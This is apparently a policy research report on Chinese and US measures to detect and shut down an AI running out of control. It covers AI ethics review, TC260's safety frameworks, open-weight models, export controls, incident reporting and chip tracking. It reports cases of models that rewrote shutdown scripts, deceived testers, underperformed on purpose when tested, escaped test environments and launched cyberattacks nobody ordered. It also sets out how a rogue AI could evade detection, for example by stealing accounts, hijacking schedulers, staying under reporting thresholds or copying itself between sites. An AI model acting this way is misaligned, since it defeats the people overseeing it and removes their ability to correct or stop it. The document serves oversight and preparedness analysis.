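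The 2026 measures on AI ethics review apply to research, whether or not it leads to a public service. They build on a 2023 ethics review system that covers all of science. Under that system, a company, university or institute doing AI research in an ethically sensitive area must set up an ethics committee, which reviews each project before it begins. A few kinds of project need a second review by outside experts. These include models that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk.

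An agent that ran a power grid would presumably need the second review, but a general coding agent might not, even though it would be more likely to be able to break into a server. In most cases, the committee that reviews a project belongs to the institution proposing it.

### In-house models and chips

The 2023 measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. DeepSeek could train a much stronger model than its public one and let its own engineers run thousands of copies, and it wouldn't have to register the model until it launched a product. The measures' training rules apply only to companies that provide a public service. Those companies must use lawful sources of training data, and the CAC can ask them where the data came from, how much there was and how workers labelled it.

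The exemption matters because a model can escape before release. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that escaped isolated test environments and broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. A Chinese company could run such a test on a model the CAC doesn't know about.

Beijing's import licences, its reported order to state-funded data centres and its plan for pooling idle capacity serve purposes other than AI safety. Ordinary telecom and cybersecurity law also requires data centres to hold a licence and keep network logs for at least six months, whatever their machines are used for. Investigators could start with those records. But no published rule requires a company to report a large training run or to tell a safety regulator how many advanced chips it holds.

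Chinese rules therefore mostly regulate public services and their content, rather than in-house training or chips. Ethics review is one exception. The proposed export controls would be another, because they would apply to listed technology even if the public cannot use it.

### Loss of control in TC260's framework

TC260 has published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 to implement the government's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). Version 1.0 covered loss of control in one sentence, in the part on ethics. That sentence described a future in which AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* still highlighted that the framework included frontier risks,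 meaning dangers from the most capable models.

In version 2.0, from September 2025, "preventing loss of control" became part of one of the framework's five principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and abuse of open-source models. TC260 also began to grade risks by where people use the AI, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to "extremely serious".

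Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance, together with the CAC's technical centre, research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface warns that AI is starting to improve itself, and that it might develop at a speed and in a direction beyond what people can foresee and control. The fifth principle is that AI should "always remain under human control".

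The most important change is that in 2026 TC260 lists an AI acquiring outside resources among the safety faults of models themselves, next to hallucination. In 2024 it treated this as a possibility for the future. TC260 now says that, to finish a task, a model may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around security, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. It cites reported cases in which some models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others performed worse on purpose once they noticed they were being tested.

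A separate entry covers agents that carry out cyberattacks nobody ordered. An agent with a legitimate goal might decide by itself to reach it through an attack, and TC260 thinks this could cause large incidents without warning. A rogue AI looking for somewhere to run would need these abilities, because it would have to get permissions it wasn't given, break into machines and avoid being switched off.

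TC260's voluntary framework also includes safety guidelines for companies that develop models, and an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It therefore covers the stage before release, which the registration rules mostly miss. In a CCTV interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng compared the framework to a ruler. The law doesn't require companies to follow the framework, but regulators can measure them against it.

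Little of the material on loss of control has become a standard so far. After version 2.0, TC260 invited experts to help write a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications. It also issued practice guidelines for responding to AI security incidents in September 2025, though Concordia AI noted that they don't explicitly address frontier risks. The *Basic Security Requirements*, the standard with the most practical force, is mainly about content.

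### Compute limits on agents

The May 2026 opinions on AI agents may contain the closest thing in China's rules to denying a rogue AI compute. According to one summary, they treat compute quotas and permissions as limits on agents. That account is second-hand, and a quota meant to control costs would be a much weaker sign of official intent than one meant for safety. The government also uses opinions as policy guidance for ministries and companies, and they usually carry no penalties of their own.

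A quota could still be useful. Suppose a company gives an agent an account limited to eight H200s. The agent could run one copy of a large open model but not a thousand, and it couldn't train a successor. The cloud company's software would enforce the limit automatically, even before anyone noticed the agent misbehaving.

A quota limits an agent only while the agent keeps to the account it was given. If it stole another customer's password, it could use that customer's quota. If it broke into the software that assigns chips to jobs, it could raise its own limit. Small cloud companies with smuggled chips may not track usage carefully.

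TC260's Framework 3.0 discusses compute mainly as something to protect from attackers. Weaknesses in chips or scheduling platforms could let an intruder steal a model's weights, hijack a training job or use up computing capacity. The framework adds that security problems could spread between linked machines of different types and owners. This is a drawback of the national computing network, since software that can send a customer's job to any of a hundred data centres might also send an intruder's. Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to install protection against human hackers, which would also hinder a rogue AI.

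In the same section on compute and its supply chain, TC260 also complains about foreign export controls, listing a cut-off of chips, software and tools by "individual countries" as a security risk. A Chinese official reading the section for priorities could reasonably conclude that buying domestic chips was as urgent as stopping hijacked computing jobs.

### Open-weight models on Chinese hardware

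Anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model. If they use it privately, they don't have to register it. China therefore has capable models on an unknown number of private servers, and no regulator has a list of them.

These models can be very good. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it beat every rival on a leaderboard for front-end coding. Moonshot published the full weights eleven days later. According to Cheung and Wang, a government that values control allows such releases because China has too few chips to match American companies, so it gains from letting developers everywhere improve its models. They add that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model whose weights are public, and that banks, ministries and the military can run it offline on classified data, with no supplier who could cut them off.

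Companies have their own reasons to release model weights. A Chinese developer with few chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*. If the weights are public, users can run the model on their own chips.

Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs spend a lot of engineering time adapting models to domestic chips. This affects which AI could run in the Chinese pool. Once a developer has adapted an open model, every owner of similar chips can benefit, so an escaped AI based on a popular Chinese open model might find suitable software already installed on Ascend servers.

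Published weights also can't be recalled. In Framework 3.0, TC260 notes that users can weaken or remove an open model's safety mechanisms, and that developers can't fix every copy when they find a flaw. The host of the CCTV interview said that version 3.0 prohibits some ways of downloading and using open-source models. But the framework is voluntary, so the prohibition does little to stop someone running a modified model on a private server.

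Several Chinese legal scholars want tiered control. At a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal held in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file it with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and come under export controls.
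- Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed.

The scholar Huang Li proposes a list of models that developers would be barred from publishing, including any that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or whose weights could help find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Cheung and Wang think support for tiered rules is growing, but none of this had become law by August 2026. That summer the commerce ministry discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). But lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models. Some had already closed models for commercial reasons. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back at least one of its best.

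A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the compute to deploy the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's security. The United States has enough compute, but it also has better models. This argument is fair for a hostile user who wants to run a million copies, but much weaker for an AI trying to survive, since one copy needs only a few servers.

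Tiered control would reduce the number of private servers with the strongest future models. It wouldn't remove models that people have already downloaded or stop a developer from running a closed model on its own chips. A ban on publishing top-tier models would leave them with the largest companies and state users, who may protect them better than a small rental company would, but who also have far more chips that an escaped model could use.

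### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed changes to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The catalogue is much older than the concern about AI, and its July 2025 revision added battery technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets that addition as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in those technologies.

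China's draft export-control list would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on important and sensitive state data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The same ban would apply to agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work. The draft would also ban exports of AI for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) describes a range from advanced large models to agents, but its headline is premature because the list was only a draft.

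Under the draft export controls, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls wouldn't cover technology that is already public, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Public comment closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out.

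Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* brief describes the controls in its heading as "not the end of open weight". *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a 2026 column in The Straits Times, agrees that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models now, but argues that it is making clear that it can. Z.ai publicly released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model while the draft was pending, which suggests that at least one leading company didn't expect immediate trouble.

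The controls would apply when technology leaves China and wouldn't limit which models anyone runs inside the country. A Chinese company could still use thousands of domestic chips to run an agent that is good at finding vulnerabilities. If developers respond to the rules by publishing less, the most dangerous models will be more concentrated inside the Chinese pool than they are now. Simpler licences for Chinese companies' own data centres abroad would slightly offset this, because some of those models would then run outside the pool.

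### Frontier risks and censorship

Concordia AI's coverage supports the fairly hopeful reading that Chinese policy is steadily giving more attention to frontier risks. The progress from one sentence in 2024 to detailed cases in 2026 fits this reading. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. Some companies are also acting, and Concordia AI's recent briefs cover a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of GLM-5.3 and new limits on cyberattacks in Moonshot's Kimi.

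Critics reply that censorship comes first and safety testing lags behind. The registration rules support this view, since a company can pass the assessment without showing that its model would accept being shut down. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's technical centre, also pointed to a gap in testing after three versions of the framework, saying in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs to build up routine professional testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components.

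Official opinion also varies on how urgent the problem is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely to happen soon. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that the CAC hasn't hurried to issue more binding rules since its generative AI rules, and exerts its influence through TC260 instead.

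Concordia AI's measurements of AI models are less encouraging than its assessment of policy. In May 2026 its monitoring project found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Policy documents can improve for years before the models do, especially if the documents aren't binding.

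Policy is moving in the direction the optimists describe, but the critics are right about what companies must do today. The CAC could close this gap fastest through registration, which companies already take seriously. If the registration assessment included tests of whether a model resists shutdown or seizes outside resources, a developer would have to run them before selling a chatbot in China, though not if it kept its best model in-house.

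## Who in China could find and stop an AI running out of control?

The company whose machines a rogue AI was using would probably have to find it. No published rule gives a Chinese agency the job of searching data centres for rogue AIs, so regulators and police would most likely hear about it from the company. Once they knew which building it was in, they could probably stop it there within hours, but a copy on one rented server could go unnoticed for months.

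Chinese officials have many ways to look into a data centre and cut it off. They designed most of these methods to control speech, fraud and crime, so they can usually learn who is using a machine but not what the machine is doing.

### What officials can see and cut off

A company that rents out servers or cloud computing needs a data centre licence from MIIT. It also has to install a system that records which customer uses which internet address and gives regulators access to the records. Investigators who have an internet address can therefore find the customer's name, the building and a manager to contact. But the licence doesn't require a list of chips, and a company that uses its machines only for its own work doesn't need a licence.

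Cloud customers have to prove who they are. The amended Cybersecurity Law requires real names for internet access, phone lines, domain names and messaging, according to CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The National People's Congress' *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) extends the requirement to server hosting and cloud services. A business customer needs a state-registered business licence, according to Microsoft, which offers a version of its cloud in China. These checks make it harder to open an account under a false name, but they don't help much if an AI steals an existing account, because the records will show the victim's name.

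The anti-fraud law also requires hosting companies to monitor for customers who support fraud, and to recheck or suspend suspicious accounts. This might catch an AI that supported itself through scams. A draft cybercrime law would also require new identity checks whenever an account showed "abnormal operations", according to Human Rights Watch's *China cybercrime bill entrenches censorship surveillance* (2026). Human Rights Watch opposes the bill because it would further reduce anonymity.

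The three state telecom operators carry nearly all of the country's internet traffic. They can measure how much data leaves an address and where it goes, though encryption hides the content. A terabyte of model weights leaving a small office at night would stand out more than it would among the traffic from a large cloud campus, where it wouldn't be noticeable. The operators can also disconnect a building. An AI inside could keep computing, but it couldn't copy itself elsewhere, earn money or take instructions. Officials can restrict communications across a whole region if the State Council approves. After the 2009 riots in Xinjiang, they cut off most internet access for about 20 million people for ten months.

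Internet traffic to other countries goes through a few state-run gateways, where the filters known as the Great Firewall block forbidden sites. On 20 August 2025 the filters broke most encrypted web connections between China and the rest of the world for 74 minutes, according to the monitoring group GFW Report, which couldn't tell whether this was deliberate. So China can probably block most internet traffic across its border quickly. This would keep out new copies of a foreign AI and cut off copies already in China from any outside, but it wouldn't help anyone find the copies in China.

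The national computing network's scheduling platforms come closest to showing what AI chips are doing in real time. Each platform records which customer submitted a job, how many chips the job uses and how long it has run, and the platform can cancel the job. But the platforms cover only the capacity that owners connect to them, and MIIT's target date for connecting most public capacity is 2028. If an intruder used chips without going through the scheduler, that use wouldn't appear as a job.

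Cutting off the electricity is the bluntest way to stop a rogue AI. State-owned grid companies supply nearly every data centre, and a regional one supplies western Inner Mongolia, where the Horinger and Ulanqab campuses are. Their meters would show a hundred-megawatt site immediately, but a server with eight H100s draws only about 10 kilowatts, which is easy to miss in an office block. Large data centres also have batteries and diesel generators that keep them running through a power cut, so somebody inside has to shut those down too.

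### AI in China's emergency plans

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should set up early warning and emergency response for AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) takes this and the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 as signs that officials are seriously considering AI catastrophes. The plan's text (Zhengzhou Daily, 2025) supports a weaker conclusion. AI security is on a long list of things to monitor, along with earthquakes, crop pests and unusual financial movements. The plan's list of emergencies includes cybersecurity incidents but not AI security.

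A rogue AI would therefore probably count as a cybersecurity incident, and the CAC would coordinate the response but not necessarily command it. Under the plan, provincial leaders normally direct the response to the two most serious grades of emergency, and city and county leaders direct the rest. If an emergency crosses provincial borders, as it could within hours if an AI copied itself from Inner Mongolia to Guangdong, the provinces work together or the central government takes over.

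The plan also calls for officials to raise the response level decisively, without waiting for damage, when an event is unlikely but extremely dangerous. That permits a provincial leader to act early against an AI running out of control, but the leader would still have to believe the warning.

### The September 2025 guide

TC260's emergency-response guide for generative AI services sorts incidents into ten categories, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Concordia AI groups these into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. TC260 wrote the guide a year before Framework 3.0, and it doesn't mention loss of control. None of the categories is for a model copying itself without permission, so an engineer might report that as a cyberattack or as tampering with a model.

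Each incident is graded from Level 1, the most serious, to Level 4, based on how important the affected service or data is, how much business is lost and how much social harm follows. Mass AI misinformation that threatens national security would be Level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be Level 2. Companies should immediately report anything at Level 3 or above, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. They should also have a response team, hold drills, monitor a model's inputs, outputs and parameters in real time, and be ready to suspend the service or retrain the model.

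This grading works badly for an AI trying to stay hidden. Before it does anything harmful, it has caused little business loss and no social harm, so it would probably get the lowest grade. It would also be easiest to stop at that stage, because it would have made the fewest copies.

Zhang and colleagues propose measures for China that the guide lacks. Developers would test models for dangerous abilities and decide in advance what to do if they find any. Compute providers, with help from the authorities, would watch their clusters for signs of a rogue AI replicating. This monitoring would be the most useful change for the problem here, because a cloud company can see activity on its own machines that no ministry can.

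### Reporting deadlines and the power to suspend

The guide is voluntary, but the CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025, bind everyone who runs a network in China. The table gives the deadlines from Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). The last column applies only to the two most serious of the four incident grades.

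| Who runs the network | First report | Report to national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure operator | Supervising department and police, within 1 hour | Within another 30 minutes |
| Central government agency | Its own cybersecurity department, within 2 hours | Within another hour |
| Anyone else | Provincial CAC, within 4 hours | Within another hour |

National officials should therefore know about a serious incident within an hour and a half if the site counts as critical infrastructure, and within five hours at an ordinary company. These deadlines are short by international standards. New York's AI safety law, for example, allows 72 hours, as Zhang and colleagues note. But in five hours a rogue AI could send two copies of itself over an ordinary gigabit line, and the time is counted only from when somebody discovers the incident.

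Companies don't have to report minor incidents. The duty begins at thresholds such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information or a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $735,000). At the early 2025 rent of 75,000 yuan a month, an AI could steal the use of an eight-chip server for five and a half years before the loss reached that threshold. A company can also report an incident because it threatens national security, but an engineer would first have to judge that an unfamiliar program poses such a threat.

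The Cybersecurity Law gives officials enough power to act once they know about a rogue AI. During an incident, they must require the operator to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to remove the danger and stop it spreading, which is broad enough to cover unplugging servers. Operators must also help the police and the state security agencies. If a company lets customers use its network without providing their real identities, or refuses to remove banned content, regulators can suspend its business or revoke its licence. The CAC can also take down public AI services that haven't registered, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

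Several agencies could order a rogue AI shut down. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* says China has no single AI regulator. The CAC coordinates, MIIT oversees telecoms and digital infrastructure, the Ministry of Public Security handles crime, and local governments handle local supervision. At a data centre, the company's own managers would most likely give the first order. If they hesitated, the provincial CAC or police would give the next one.

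### How fast past incidents ended

The best recent example of a fast response is Kuaishou's handling of an attack on its video platform, which has hundreds of millions of users. At about 10 p.m. on 22 December 2025, attackers used roughly 17,000 bot accounts to flood the platform with pornographic and violent livestreams, according to *AI-powered cyberattack on Kuaishou exposes need to bolster defenses* (Li, 2025). The attack lasted about 90 minutes. Kuaishou shut down all livestreaming around midnight, then restored it gradually and reported the attack to the police, according to Asia News Network's *‘Has Kuaishou gone mad?’*.

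That attack was obvious and involved content the government cares about more than almost anything else, yet the company still took between one and a half and two hours to end it. It did so by turning off the whole livestreaming service, because its moderators couldn't remove the bad streams fast enough. The company did this itself, and the police got involved afterwards.

Regulators also moved quickly in early 2026, when the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments. They restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and China's national computer emergency team warned that it might delete users' emails and data. An industry body told organisations to shut down abnormal agents as soon as they found them. But OpenClaw was popular software that people had installed openly, so the authorities didn't have to search for it.

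Less visible incidents have lasted far longer. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell a Shanghai police database with information on about a billion people. Security researchers found that it had been open to anyone on the internet for more than a year, since at least April 2021, without the police noticing. Large companies don't always report problems on time. Alibaba's cloud division discovered Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, and told the software's American maintainers on 24 November 2021. MIIT learned of it from someone else about two weeks later, and suspended a security partnership with the division for six months.

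### Chips and sites outside the usual oversight

Chinese authorities could find many of the smuggled Nvidia chips by asking their owners, since owning them is legal in China. But Nvidia doesn't know who has the chips, and the owners have good reasons to keep quiet. Publicity could expose their suppliers to American prosecutors, and Chinese officials want them to buy Chinese chips.

The problem at badly run local data centres is that staff pay too little attention to notice suspicious activity, such as a supposedly idle server running at full power. Private clusters are even less visible, because a company that trains models in-house has no outside customers who might complain that their jobs are slow.

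China's civilian regulators have little authority over military computers because the Cybersecurity Law leaves military networks to the Central Military Commission. The armed forces probably guard their machines better than companies that rent out computing power do. But if an AI did get in, the Cyberspace Administration of China might never hear about it, and a foreign government almost certainly wouldn't.

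Officials may also hide trouble. The national plan forbids concealing emergencies or reporting them late, falsely or incompletely, and it makes local Party and government leaders personally accountable for how they respond. This is meant to encourage honest reports, but it also gives an official who has promoted a data centre a reason not to report a problem there. From 2017 to 2021, Xiao Yi, the Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, supported a cryptocurrency company whose machines at one point used about a tenth of the city's electricity. According to Chinese investigators, Xiao had local departments hide this by falsifying statistics and reclassifying the electricity use. A court later sentenced Xiao to life in prison, mainly for bribery.

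### One warning at two sites

Suppose a security company in Shanghai discovers at 10 p.m. that an AI has escaped from a test and is running at two internet addresses. One belongs to a large cloud company's campus in Inner Mongolia, and the other to a small company in an eastern city that rents out a few eight-chip servers.

At the campus, the night engineer looks up the address and finds the account within minutes. If the AI has stayed inside that account, the engineer can suspend the account, disconnect the servers and keep their disks for investigators. The AI could be off by 10:30. The cloud company would still need to search its logs for other copies, and it would have to report by 11 p.m. if the campus counts as critical infrastructure, or by 2 a.m. if it doesn't.

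Stopping the AI is harder if it has broken into the software that assigns chips to jobs. The engineer then can't trust the list of what is running, and the safe choice is to disconnect and power down whole halls. Horinger has around 100,000 chips, and shutting it down would interrupt every customer's work on the word of one security company. The engineer asks a manager, the manager asks an executive, and the executive probably asks the CAC. The response is most likely to stall there, because an official will want proof. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how Chinese AI policy swings between control and growth, so the official may be more afraid of shutting down a flagship campus by mistake in a year when Beijing is worried about the economy.

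The small company is slow for other reasons. The telecom operator can match the address to a building in an hour or so, but nobody at the building answers the phone until morning. The landlord's records name a customer who has rented the servers to a second customer, who bought the chips from a smuggler and wants to avoid inspection. The four-hour reporting deadline hasn't started, because nobody at the company has noticed the problem. Police could order the telecom operator to disconnect the building overnight. That would inconvenience only a few tenants, but a local duty officer may not think a strange program justifies it. By the time someone reaches the right server, the AI may have copied itself elsewhere, and the police would have to start again with a new address.

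Once they find the server, a technician can easily stop it by unplugging it. The owner then loses about 2,500 yuan ($370) a day in rent, at early 2025 prices.

### Can an authoritarian state simply switch it off?

The closest real test of whether China's government could stop a rogue AI with one order is its 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin miners run large numbers of specialised computers that compete to solve puzzles for new coins. Like AI chips, these computers sit in warehouses and use a lot of power. In April 2021, China had 46% of the world's mining capacity, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

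In May 2021 the State Council called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. Inner Mongolia had already begun closing its mines, and on 18 June officials in Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mining projects within two days. The world's mining capacity roughly halved between mid-May and early July. Anyone can estimate that capacity from how fast the network solves its puzzles, so miners couldn't have faked the drop by hiding their location. The drop was about as large as China's entire share, which suggests that most Chinese machines shut down for a while.

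Not all the miners stayed offline. The Cambridge researchers measured China's share of world mining at zero in July and August, then at 22% in September. They locate miners by their internet addresses, and think many had carried on in secret behind foreign addresses and then stopped bothering to hide. Four years after the ban, China was still the world's third-largest mining country. Reuters reported in November 2025 that it was back to about 14% of world mining, helped by cheap surplus electricity and by local governments that had built too many data centres.

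The mining ban is good evidence that the Chinese state can shut down a whole industry, but it took weeks, and the buildings officials targeted were conspicuous because they used so much power. AI chips would be easier to shut down in some ways, because there are fewer of them and the biggest owners are companies that depend on the government's goodwill and would obey an order the same night. Unlike the miners, who were protecting their income, those companies have no stake in protecting a rogue AI.

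But Beijing wanted to get rid of mining, whereas it wants AI data centres and would be reluctant to turn them all off. It would have to find the few machines that mattered, and the mining ban is much weaker evidence that it could do that. The standard for success is also much higher. A crackdown that closes 90% of mines has worked, but if a tenth of China's AI chips escaped a shutdown, they would provide 300,000 to 500,000 H100e, enough to run tens of thousands of copies of a large model. Even a complete blackout would leave the AI's weights on disk, and somebody would have to find and erase them before the power came back.

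## How far do American and allied controls reach into China?

American export controls limit how many AI chips China gets. They give Washington very little control over how a chip is used once it is in a Chinese data centre, and none over Huawei's Ascend chips. If a rogue AI were running in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, no American or European official could order anyone there to switch it off, and halting all chip sales that day wouldn't slow it down.

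Limiting the supply of chips is different from governing their use, though people often confuse the two, partly because both are called controlling compute. A government limits supply at the factory and the border, and the effect builds up over years. To govern use, it needs someone who can look inside the data centre and act within hours. Ansari points out that export controls rely on somebody being able to check on a buyer after the sale, notice a diverted chip and stop banned users from renting similar ones, but don't provide these abilities. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

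Several existing and proposed tools might reach further.

| Tool | Status in early December 2026 | Nvidia chip in China | Ascend chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on H200 licences | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping | Buyer must screen users | No effect |
| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law | Could show roughly where newly sold chips are | No effect |
| Nvidia's tracking software | Announced for smaller clouds outside the US | Works only if the owner runs it | No effect |
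| Customer checks by Western clouds | Mostly voluntary | No effect | No effect |
| Limits on renting chips abroad | New rules, with a stricter bill pending | No effect | No effect |
| Limits on servicing chipmaking machines | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law | No effect | Could slow production of new ones |

### The conditions on H200 sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the US conditions for selling H200s to China. The rule covers chips with up to about a third more arithmetic and memory speed than an H200. Most of the conditions protect American customers or limit the number of chips. The exporter must show that no American buyer will wait longer because of the sale, and shipments to China can't exceed half the number shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory tests samples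 from each shipment before it leaves. The US government also takes 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

A few conditions cover what happens to the chips in China. The buyer must screen its customers and keep barred ones, such as companies that supply the Chinese military, from using the chips remotely. The exporter must list the remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and describe the buyer's physical security. Anyone who wants to pass the chips on to another owner inside China needs a new licence, which the bureau will normally refuse.

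These conditions concern who uses the chip and wouldn't reveal which program it was running. If a rogue AI stole an approved customer's account, the records would still show an approved customer. The bureau plans to check the exporters' statements by any method it considers appropriate, but its officers can't inspect a Chinese data centre without the Chinese government's permission. Under its October 2022 policy, the bureau waits until a government has blocked an inspection for 60 days before it begins moving the company onto a list of unverified buyers, while a rogue AI could copy itself to another building in two or three hours.

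The conditions also cover few chips. About 40,000 H200s, roughly 1% of China's stock, had reached the mainland by November 2026. If a buyer broke the conditions, Washington could refuse it more chips and Nvidia could withhold updates and repairs, but the chips it already had would keep running.

### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make exporters track advanced chips after the chips leave the United States. The draft allows inspections of data centres, written assurances from companies, or electronic "pings" from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

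The bill is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that the head of an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing at up to 65%.

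A ping limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 100 kilometres away. If smugglers had moved the chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

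Delays in real networks make locating a chip by ping less accurate. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Shenzhen is about 20 miles from central Hong Kong, where 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in November, so even a working ping might not show that those chips had crossed into the mainland.

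Chipmakers disagree, at least in public, about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents them in Washington, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalls that Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The software combines server data with the same kind of timing and covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), while Nvidia makes several million chips a year.

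Tracking is most useful before a chip reaches China. If a chip in Malaysia stops responding, Nvidia knows something is wrong and can refuse to sell its owner more chips. Nvidia doesn't know where the chip went, because a smuggler can keep it off the internet. The million or more H100e of smuggled chips already in China would stay untracked unless their owners chose to install the tracking software.

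Location data could still help in an emergency if the Chinese authorities wanted help, since they have no list of smuggled chips either. But knowing where a chip is doesn't let anyone turn it off or see what it is running. Chips that enforce limits on their own use would do more, but Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get them into wide use. Even a design that both governments wanted would therefore not be in wide use until the early 2030s.

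### Customer checks and rented chips

Cloud companies could check their customers more carefully. Their billing records already show who rents which chips and for how long, and Ansari considers these records usable for governance today. Some researchers want companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue an alert as the total approaches a legal threshold. A customer can get around this by renting from several companies.

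An escaped AI might not need a cluster large enough to be reported. The American executive order of 2023, now revoked, required reports on clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, which is about 50,000 H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic. That is more than 6,000 times the capacity of one eight-chip server. Checks designed to detect the training of a frontier model won't detect a finished model running on a server that size.

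Western customer checks don't extend to Chinese clouds, or even to American clouds in China. Chinese companies operate the mainland versions of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, under Chinese law. Microsoft's partner is VNET, which also runs the large campus at Ulanqab. Microsoft would have to ask VNET to shut down a server in Beijing.

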